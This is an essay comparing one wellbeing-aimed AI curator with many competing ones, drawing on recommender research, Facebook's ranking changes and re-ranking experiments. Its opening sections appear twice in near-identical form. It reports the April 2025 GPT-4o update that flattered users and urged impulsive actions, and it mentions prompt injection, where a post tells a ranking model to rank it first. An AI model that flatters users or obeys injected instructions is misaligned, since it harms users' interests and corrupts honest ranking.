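# One wellbeing-optimizing AI curator or many competing AI intermediaries for human attention

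## The two arrangements being compared

A curator is a system that selects and orders what a person sees, hears or is told. Examples include the ranked feed in a social media app, a search engine, the home page of a video service, and a chat assistant that answers a question by drawing on a dozen web pages. People need curators because there is far more to read and watch than anyone has time for. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) point out in *Push and Pull* that past a certain scale somebody has to do the sorting, and whoever controls the sorting gains influence over everyone who relies on it.

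In one arrangement, a single AI system built to serve people's wellbeing curates for everybody; in the other, many AI systems compete for users. Neither exists today in pure form. Google handles close to 90% of web searches, as Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar note in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), but its video service, YouTube, competes with Meta's apps for people's time.

### What a curator does, step by step

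Most commercial curators share a basic design, described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) with the help of engineers from Meta, Google and Spotify. The system starts with a pool of items, from which moderators and software have removed whatever breaks the rules. A fast, rough filter cuts this pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and turns the predictions into a score. A last pass compares the high-scoring items with one another, so that the user doesn't get ten posts in a row on one subject.

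The social network X offers a real example, because it has published the source code of its "For You" feed. (Its owner, Elon Musk, conceded that the algorithm "is dumb and needs massive improvements", according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.) In the version that X (2026) released in May, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for likely matches. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts and muted keywords. A model adapted from the Grok language model then reads the user's history and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each post. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are on the list, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

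score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The user sees the highest-scoring posts, and whatever the user does next is added to the history the model uses to make its next predictions.

A made-up example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on its weights, which are a judgment about what the feed is for. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.19. An infuriating post, with chances of 4%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.34 and ranks higher. If the weight of a reply is cut from 10 to 2, the pleasant post scores 0.11 and the infuriating one −0.06, so the order flips even though the predictions haven't changed.

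### Engagement, wellbeing and two kinds of preference

Clicks, replies, watch time and return visits are collectively called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or another party. Engagement is therefore only a proxy for value. Wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes, is much harder to measure. Researchers largely disagree on how to define it. Some use outside conditions such as employment and crime, while others ask people how far they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent." Wellbeing also changes over months or years, far more slowly than a platform can record clicks.

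Using engagement as a guide assumes that what people do shows what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes this with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who assumes the guest wants more because the bowl is empty can make things worse despite meaning well.

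The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, there is some chance that the forward-looking self is done and gains nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

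Suppose, for illustration, that the forward-looking self wants ten items on average, each worth 1.2, and that each item takes time worth 1 to the user elsewhere. The ten wanted items then bring a net gain of 2. The hook adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items, each a loss of 1. At *p* = ½, the average session grows to eleven items and the net gain falls to 1. At *p* = ⅔, the session grows to twelve items and the net gain is zero. If *p* is any higher, the user is better off never opening the app, and quits. Up to that point, the company would have seen engagement rise steadily.

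The platform in this model aims to make users happy but misreads the evidence, so removing its competitors would not fix the problem. Real signals may well be biased in the same direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

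## The two arrangements being compared

A curator is a system that selects and orders what a person sees or hears. Examples include the ranked feed in a social media app, a search engine, the home page of a video service and a chat assistant that answers a question using several web pages. People need curators because there is far more to read and watch than anyone has time for. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) point out in *Push and Pull* that past a certain scale somebody has to do the sorting, and whoever controls it gains influence.

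The first arrangement gives that influence to a single AI system, built to serve people's wellbeing, that curates for everybody, while the second leaves it to many systems that compete for users. Neither exists today in pure form. Google has close to 90% of the search market, as Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar note in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), but its video service YouTube competes with Meta's apps for people's evening hours.

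### What a curator does, step by step

Most commercial curators share a basic design. Academics and staff from companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify describe it roughly as follows in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Moderators and software remove items that break the rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and turns the predictions into a score. Many systems then compare the highest-scoring items with one another, so that the user doesn't get ten posts in a row on one subject.

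The social network X offers a real example, because it has published the source code of its "For You" feed. (Its owner, Elon Musk, conceded that the algorithm "is dumb and needs massive improvements", according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.) In the version that X (2026) released in May, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for likely matches. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts and muted keywords. A model adapted from the Grok language model then reads the user's history and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each post. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are on the list, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

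score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The user sees the highest-scoring items, and what they do next becomes part of the history the model uses to make its next predictions.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.19. An infuriating post, with chances of 4%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.34 and ranks higher. If someone cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the pleasant post scores 0.11 and the infuriating one −0.06, so the pleasant post ranks higher. Choosing that weight is a judgment about what the feed is for.

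### Engagement, wellbeing and two kinds of preference

Clicks, replies, watch time and return visits are collectively called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or someone else. Engagement is therefore only a proxy for value. Wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes, is different and much harder to measure. Researchers largely disagree even on its definition. Some look at outside conditions such as employment and crime, while others ask people how far they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent." Wellbeing can also take months or years to change, far longer than it takes to record a click.

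The use of engagement rests on the assumption that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue against it in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who nearly empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who treats the eating as proof that the guest wants more can make things worse by refilling the bowl.

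The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, there is some chance that the forward-looking self is done and gains nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

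Suppose the forward-looking self wants ten items on average, each worth 1.2, and each item takes time worth 1 to the user elsewhere. The ten wanted items bring a net gain of 2. The hook adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, each a loss of 1. At *p* = ½, the hook adds one item, so the session averages eleven items and the net gain is 1. At *p* = ⅔, the session averages twelve items and the net gain is zero. If *p* rises any higher, the user is better off never opening the app and quits, though the company would have seen engagement rise steadily until then.

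The platform in this model aims to make users happy but misreads the evidence, so removing its competitors would not fix the error. Real signals may well be biased in the same direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

The alternative is to ask users for their stated preferences. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time. These answers can capture judgments that clicks miss, but they are scarce, they change with the wording of the question, and people like to give answers that make them look good. Stray and colleagues describe a common compromise in which a company trains a model on the few survey answers it has to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions are still a proxy, and somebody has to keep checking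 them against real answers.

### How assistants and agents differ from feeds

A feed relies mostly on past behaviour to guess what interests a user. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) calls this "passive ranking", because the user has no direct way to tell the system what they want now. With a chat assistant, the user can say so. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of asking an assistant to avoid emotionally intense material this week, or to find a quiet hotel rather than a photogenic one.

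Assistants are therefore partly an advance for stated preference, but they also narrow what the user sees. A feed ranks whole posts and a traditional search engine ranks whole pages, whereas an AI system can pull fragments from many pages and recombine them, as Wojtowicz and colleagues observe. The reader may never see what it left out, and its reply may offer only one or two options where a list would have offered twenty. A request in plain language also doesn't settle what a person wants, since today's instruction may conflict with last month's resolution. Liu and colleagues ask which version of the user an assistant should serve in that case, and they treat this as a moral question as much as a technical one.

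A personal agent also acts for the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants that detect when a television the user bought has dropped in price, check the shop's policy and start a refund request once the user approves. A curator that deals with other services on a person's behalf in this way is an intermediary. Kapoor and colleagues sort intermediaries by whether they represent one side, as a lawyer should, or go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does; by whose interests they advance; and by how far they shape the relationship they mediate. An AI agent may be a user agent, which acts for the person, or a platform agent, which acts for the company offering the content or goods.

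In a nine-country survey, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who expects "a single entity that I can talk to" for whatever the executive needs. That would mean one intermediary per person, but those intermediaries could all come from one company or from hundreds.

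### What "one" and "many" can mean

"One curator" can mean one operator, one model, one objective or one policy, and a system can have one of these without the others. X is one operator with one scoring formula, yet two people who open the app at the same time see different posts. An operator could also let each user choose the objective, so that one person's feed favours news and another's encourages an earlier bedtime. Ten assistants with different brand names can run on the same underlying model, and a flaw in that model may turn up in all ten, even though customers see a market. Companies with separately built models may still all maximize watch time. A government could also impose a single policy on every company, such as a ban on autoplay for children, without making their operators, models or objectives any less varied.

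*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components produce more similar outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more similar. Sharing foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt for particular products, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. Counting brands therefore overstates the variety in a market, but counting models may understate it, since products adapted from the same model can behave differently.

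Philosophers and computer scientists call it a monoculture when one algorithm makes all the decisions of a kind, and a polyculture when several different algorithms make them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality they could judge only roughly. Firms that each had their own estimate chose better people than firms that shared one estimate, but a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did slightly better still. In principle, then, one system can contain the knowledge of many, though a single operator would still control it, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that anyone could build such an ensemble in practice.

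"Many" intermediaries can mean competing platforms, curators or agents. Competition disciplines a company only to the extent that users can leave, and how easily they can leave differs among the three. When platforms compete, a user who dislikes the ranking has to leave the platform, and with it the friends and posts that are only there. When curators compete on one platform, the user keeps the account and swaps the ranking software, known as middleware. When agents compete, the user chooses among agents, each of which deals with many platforms on the user's behalf. Kapoor and colleagues expect leaving an agent to be harder than leaving a website, since an agent may have spent years learning about its user and a new one starts from nothing.

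### The case for each side

Suppose a single curator aims at its users' wellbeing and succeeds. It can show someone less when less is better, or recommend a dull article that matters over a gripping one that doesn't, without losing that person's time to a rival. A competing curator with the same aim may lose users to a less scrupulous service if it shows the same restraint. The single curator may also understand people better, because a change of career or a health problem affects what someone reads, buys and watches, and today each platform sees only part of that. Hedden and Raghavan note that outcomes under a monoculture trace back to one algorithm, which may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove.

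The argument for many curators begins with doubt about that supposition. People disagree about what a good life is, and a company's description of its own aims proves little. With several curators, a user who suspects a problem with one can try another and compare. If one fails, the others keep running, and a post that one wrongly buries may surface on another. Variety can help even when no curator fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even when it is more accurate for any one member alone. The paper models decisions such as hiring, where firms compete for the same candidates, so the result applies to reading and watching only by analogy.

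A fair comparison assumes curators of similar quality under both arrangements. Each side often compares its own ideal with the other side's reality, setting a perfectly benevolent curator against today's attention markets or a perfectly informed market against today's monopolists, which decides the result in advance. If the curators are all aligned, meaning that their working aims match their users' interests, the question is whether competition adds anything or spoils good intentions. If they are all flawed, the question is whether mistakes spread further with one curator or with many, and who can stop them. Hedden and Raghavan's finding in favour of polyculture carries the same kind of condition, since it holds if the single algorithm is on a par with each of the several. The arrangement may also affect how likely a curator is to be aligned, because competition could reward good aims or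 punish them, but that effect needs its own evidence and can't be assumed.

### Three tests

"Safer" can mean at least three things: a better average outcome, a less terrible worst outcome, or a better chance of correcting mistakes. Two arrangements can have the same average outcome but different worst outcomes. Suppose any curator has a 1 in 20 chance each year of developing a fault that seriously harms all its users. On average, 5% of people are harmed each year, whether one curator serves everyone or ten curators each serve a tenth of the population and fail independently. But the single curator has a 1 in 20 chance each year of harming everyone at once, while the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. Smaller failures are more frequent with ten curators, since at least one fails in about 40% of years. If all ten run on one model and the fault is in the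 model, the chance of universal harm is again 1 in 20.

Correctability is how readily a fault can be fixed once it appears. A single operator can send one repair to everyone overnight, which is an advantage if the operator sees the fault and wants to fix it. If it doesn't, users have nothing to compare the service with and nowhere else to go. A curator could do slightly better than any alternative for ten years and still fail on correctability in the eleventh, because people's idea of a good life has changed but what the system optimizes for hasn't. With many curators, someone is more likely to notice a fault and leave. But one company's repair doesn't help the other companies' users, and no company can repair harm caused by the competition itself on its own.

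## How a curator can aim at wellbeing, and how the aim goes wrong

A curator can aim at wellbeing only through something it can measure. The options range from clicks, which arrive by the billion within seconds, to mental health questionnaires, which a few thousand people might fill in twice a year. The closer a signal is to wellbeing, the slower and scarcer it generally is. Companies keep most of what they know private, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what staff from seven large platforms said at a day-long workshop, along with published and leaked test results.

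### Signals a curator could use

Engagement is the easiest signal to collect, and it carries information. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what the rules allow get more engagement, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. Engagement is also easy to game. A 2019 analysis found that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users, and mostly reposted copied material that had already done well.

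A rating, such as a like, a star score or a thumbs-down, at least expresses an opinion. But people rarely give negative ones. Facebook users click negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Some people also rate strategically, reporting or blocking posts to bury them for everyone else. Ratings also reward whatever pleases people at the moment they rate. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users after being trained on their thumbs-up clicks. Curators can partly guard against these problems by looking for approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that attracted a like-minded one.

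Surveys can reach a random sample, which removes the bias toward people who choose to press feedback buttons. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts. In a 15-day test on political posts, Facebook ranked posts partly by users' predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Prediction is the weak point, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers. A company can also test different wordings of a survey question until one produces the answers it wants.

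Long-run retention, meaning whether people still use the service months later, corrects some errors because a feed that annoys people eventually loses them. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but recovered and then grew within three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company relying on the usual one- or two-week test would have got both decisions wrong. Retention can also mislead, since people return out of habit or because their friends are there. It would be even less informative under a single curator, because users who stay would have nowhere else to go.

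Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, prefer to aim at considered preferences, meaning what people would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Nobody can observe those choices directly. The nearest thing on most platforms is a settings page, where the outcome depends heavily on the default. On Meta's apps, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures what people would want on reflection. Goals stated in plain language may come closer, but they allow another form of cheating called prompt injection, in which a post includes text instructing the ranking model to put it first.

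Outside measures of mental health, such as the WHO-5 questionnaire, come closest to measuring wellbeing itself. But they also change with jobs, illnesses and love affairs, which have much larger effects than most of what a feed does. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. By the standard formula, a test needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that size, and about 39,000 in each for a shift of 0.02 SD. Only a very large operator can run many such tests, which is an argument for scale, though not necessarily for monopoly. The scores can also mislead. If a company surveys only its current users, the average rises whenever unhappy people quit.

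### Why an incomplete measure does harm

A curator could combine all these signals and still leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimizes an incomplete score. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better, but the system's score counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. The first theorem is that if the system settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

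Suppose a feed gives a share x of its space to posts that start conversations and the remaining share, y = 1 − x, to posts that are quietly useful. Suppose also that the user's wellbeing is √x + √y, so an extra post of either kind adds more when the feed has fewer of that kind. An even split gives the highest possible wellbeing, √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. A curator that measures only x sets x = 1, which gives a wellbeing of 1.00.

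If the feed starts at x = 0.2, wellbeing is 1.34, and raising x improves it until x reaches 0.5, so someone who tested the measure early on would have concluded that it worked. Wellbeing then falls, and at x = 0.8 it is back at 1.34. The final step from 0.99 to 1 lowers it by 0.09, nearly a quarter of the whole fall from the peak.

In this example the loss is limited because y can't go below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, if an attribute missing from the score can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete score eventually takes people's wellbeing below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing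 of the community. Whichever two of these go into the score, overall value rises at first and later collapses.

Real curators don't optimize without limit, and what they measure sometimes rises along with what they don't. A clearer article may be both more read and more useful. The theorems also allow people to avoid the problem by continually revising the score. In the example, people would have the curator raise x while x is scarce, and change the target once x passes 0.5. This works only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react, doesn't obstruct them, and somebody notices that y is shrinking. Competition doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice, since ten curators that all measure x will all set x = 1, though a rival that measures y might reveal the loss.

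### Facebook's 2018 attempt

Facebook tried to change its News Feed's target in January 2018. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018) as more connection with people and less consumption of media "in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than interacting with others, and warned that time on the site would probably fall. Fortune (2018) reported that it fell by roughly 5%. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) revealed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

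Facebook's new target was "meaningful social interactions", which it had to turn into numbers. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to how the people involved knew each other, but a friendly comment earned no more than an angry one. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note quoted by CNN Business, though a spokeswoman said Facebook had drawn on significant research and tested various versions.

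The change worked by its own measure. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform"; one of its hits was a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

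Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and none of this shows how much angrier politics became overall. A company survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. But if parties wrote nastier posts because of the algorithm, people in both groups were reading them, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm to both.

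The emoji weights offer a cleaner test. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew the "angry" reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. The formula still promoted far more affection than rage overall, as the Cato Institute objected, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and both carried the same weight. But that total doesn't show which posts ranked high because of anger. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that when Facebook finally set the weight of "angry" to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. Before that change, Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even with half that score.

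Larger repairs met resistance. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health posts in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if the change reduced interaction too much. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", the head of the team wrote after meeting him, referring to the new target, meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted this target for the sake of wellbeing, but was now judging corrections to it by whether they lowered MSI. Platform veterans writing in Lawfare dispute the idea that companies care only about engagement, since a company that wants its platform to last has to keep it healthy. Fear of losing users can give a company reason to care about both how they feel and how much they comment.

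### What moved when researchers changed the ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking showed users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking put first for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

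The tweets that engagement ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier, slightly happier, and worse about the other side after reading them. They rated the chosen tweets as slightly more worth seeing overall (by 0.06 SD), but the chosen political tweets as less worth seeing (by 0.18 SD). Engagement ranking therefore failed only in part, most clearly on politics.

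Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small and half of it was selected for engagement, so a larger one might have offered more civil opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and the feed did not tilt toward the user's own side.

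The audit couldn't show whether a different feed would change people over time. To test this, researchers have used browser extensions that re-rank a real feed before the user sees it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for a week with 1,256 users of X. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them far down some participants' feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues followed 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives that, for example, promoted posts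 showing compassion and curiosity or added news from 95 credible sources.

| Outcome | One week on X, hostile posts moved down | Six months on three platforms, average of five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the other party (100-degree scale) | 2.1 degrees warmer | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees narrower |
| Anger and sadness | Down 5.1 and 3.7 points out of 100 while reading; no significant change afterwards | No significant change |
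| Time spent | No significant change | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |
| Experiences on the platforms | Not measured | 0.038 SD worse |
| General wellbeing | Not measured | No significant change |

The effect on political hostility is small but looks real. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the plausible values for warming toward the other party ranged from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which barely excludes zero, but participants who saw more hostile posts cooled by almost the same amount. American partisan animosity has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a narrowing of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. The effect is tiny compared with the differences between people, since the full polarization index fell by 0.027 SD. The extension didn't work on phones and couldn't change what people chose to post, so a platform that made the same change for everyone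 might see a larger effect.

Although hostility fell, participants in the six-month experiment reported slightly worse experiences on average, mostly because of two rankings: one that added news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 SD with no significant worsening of reported experience. Most of the new rankings increased time spent on X, so a company could have adopted them there without losing attention to a rival, but on Facebook it would have lost a little.

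None of these experiments shows a feed making people's lives go better. The measures of wellbeing may have been too coarse to detect an effect, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey in the six-month experiment, though dropout didn't differ between the groups. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Diet videos may have no effect on most viewers but seriously harm someone with an eating disorder, and an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change in a tenth of them. A curator judged by its worst outcomes would have to look specifically for the people it harms.

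### Whose idea of a good life

Somebody has to decide what counts as wellbeing before anyone can measure it. On the WHO-5 questionnaire, which Stray and colleagues used, people report how often they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their days interesting. A human rights campaigner or the parent of a newborn may score badly for a year without regretting their choices. A curator judged by these scores could improve its results by hiding news of atrocities from the campaigner.

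The problem grows when one system serves many people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats combining the preferences of everyone an AI system affects as part of the alignment problem. Suppose Ana cares only about calm and Ben only about being well informed. Ana's wellbeing is √x and Ben's is √y, where x and y are the shares of a feed that serve each aim. If they share one feed, an even split maximizes their total wellbeing and gives each of them 0.71. With separate feeds, each gets 1.00. One operator can provide both feeds, so the example is an argument only against giving everyone the same objective. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a working system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their own feeds by any of 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

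Personal objectives don't cover effects on other people. Ana's feed may suit her perfectly and still make her more contemptuous of Ben. The stated-preference feed on Twitter posed roughly this risk. Lazar and colleagues note that someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate but have no button to press for it. Serving such aims means overriding some individual choices, so a curator that does this can be accused of paternalism, of replacing people's judgment of what is good for them with its own.

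The experiments make this charge harder to dismiss. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) found that moving antidemocratic posts down a feed reduced partisan animosity, while putting warnings on them backfired with conservatives. People rarely notice a missing post, so they can't argue with its removal as they can with a warning. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Those participants had agreed to take part, but ordinary users of a re-ranked feed would not have, and they could easily become suspicious. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was "a cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

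Abolishing ranking does not solve the problem of paternalism, because any order a feed uses favours some content over other content. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most often. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, compared with an engagement ranking that included quality filters.

A better answer is to let users state the goals themselves. A curator could then help someone keep to a bedtime they chose, rather than choosing it for them. Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders that keep a plain-language description of the user's preferences, which the user can read and correct, and that search the open web on the user's behalf. The description could include wider aims, such as hearing from political opponents who argue in good faith. The description would still need checking, because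 a curator can change the preferences it serves.

Most people may never write such a description. Most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than the follow button, although one platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting people and making the controls easier to find. People may find it easier to talk to an assistant than to use a settings page, but the operator's default still determines what they see if they say nothing.

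## What happens when everyone depends on the same system

When most people leave a default alone, a fault in it reaches nearly all of a curator's users. In the earlier example, each curator had a 1 in 20 chance of failing each year, so it was almost impossible for ten independent curators to all fail in the same year and harm everyone. Real curators are unlikely to be independent, because their makers train them on much of the same text and the same kinds of clicks.

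### How often everyone fails at once

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple formula for systems that share some of their risk. Let π be the chance of a shock that brings down every system together, and α the chance that a system fails by itself when there is no shock. With *m* systems:

chance that all fail = π + (1 − π) × α<sup>m</sup>

Suppose half of each curator's 5% risk comes from a shared cause. Then π is 2.5%, α is about 2.6%, and all ten curators fail together in 2.5% of years. A hundred curators would fail together just as often, because adding curators shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible.

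| | Everyone harmed | At least one curator fails | Average share of people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curator | 5% of years | 5% of years | 5% |
| Ten independent curators | 1 year in 10 trillion | 40% of years | 5% |
| Ten curators, half the risk shared | 2.5% of years | 25% of years | 5% |

The average is the same in every row, so variety only replaces rare total failures with frequent partial ones. That is better if harming everyone is more than ten times as bad as harming a tenth of the population, which it often is, because people whose curator still works can warn and help the others. If the damage grows with the square of the number of people harmed, a single curator would have to cut its annual risk to 0.7% to match ten independent curators, or to 2.8% to match ten that share half their risk. One operator with a very large safety budget might reach 2.8%.

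Having many curators is worse than having one when a single curator's failure can hurt everybody. For example, a curator that starts a bank run by promoting a false rumour also hurts depositors who have never used it. Such harm would occur in 25% to 40% of years with ten curators, compared with 5% with one.

### One update in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2025). Besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference".

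OpenAI had not intended this, but its written policy did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The company's published specification for how its models should behave has a whole section against sycophancy, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025).

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after releasing it. The withdrawal depended on people noticing the fault. They could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, or with a rival assistant, and they could complain in places that OpenAI didn't run. The same change spread over two years would have been much harder to spot. If one system curated everything for everyone, it would also control how many people saw complaints about it.

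### When the more accurate algorithm gives worse results

A shared system can do harm even when it works as intended, because everyone who chooses from the same list repeats its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate on its list.

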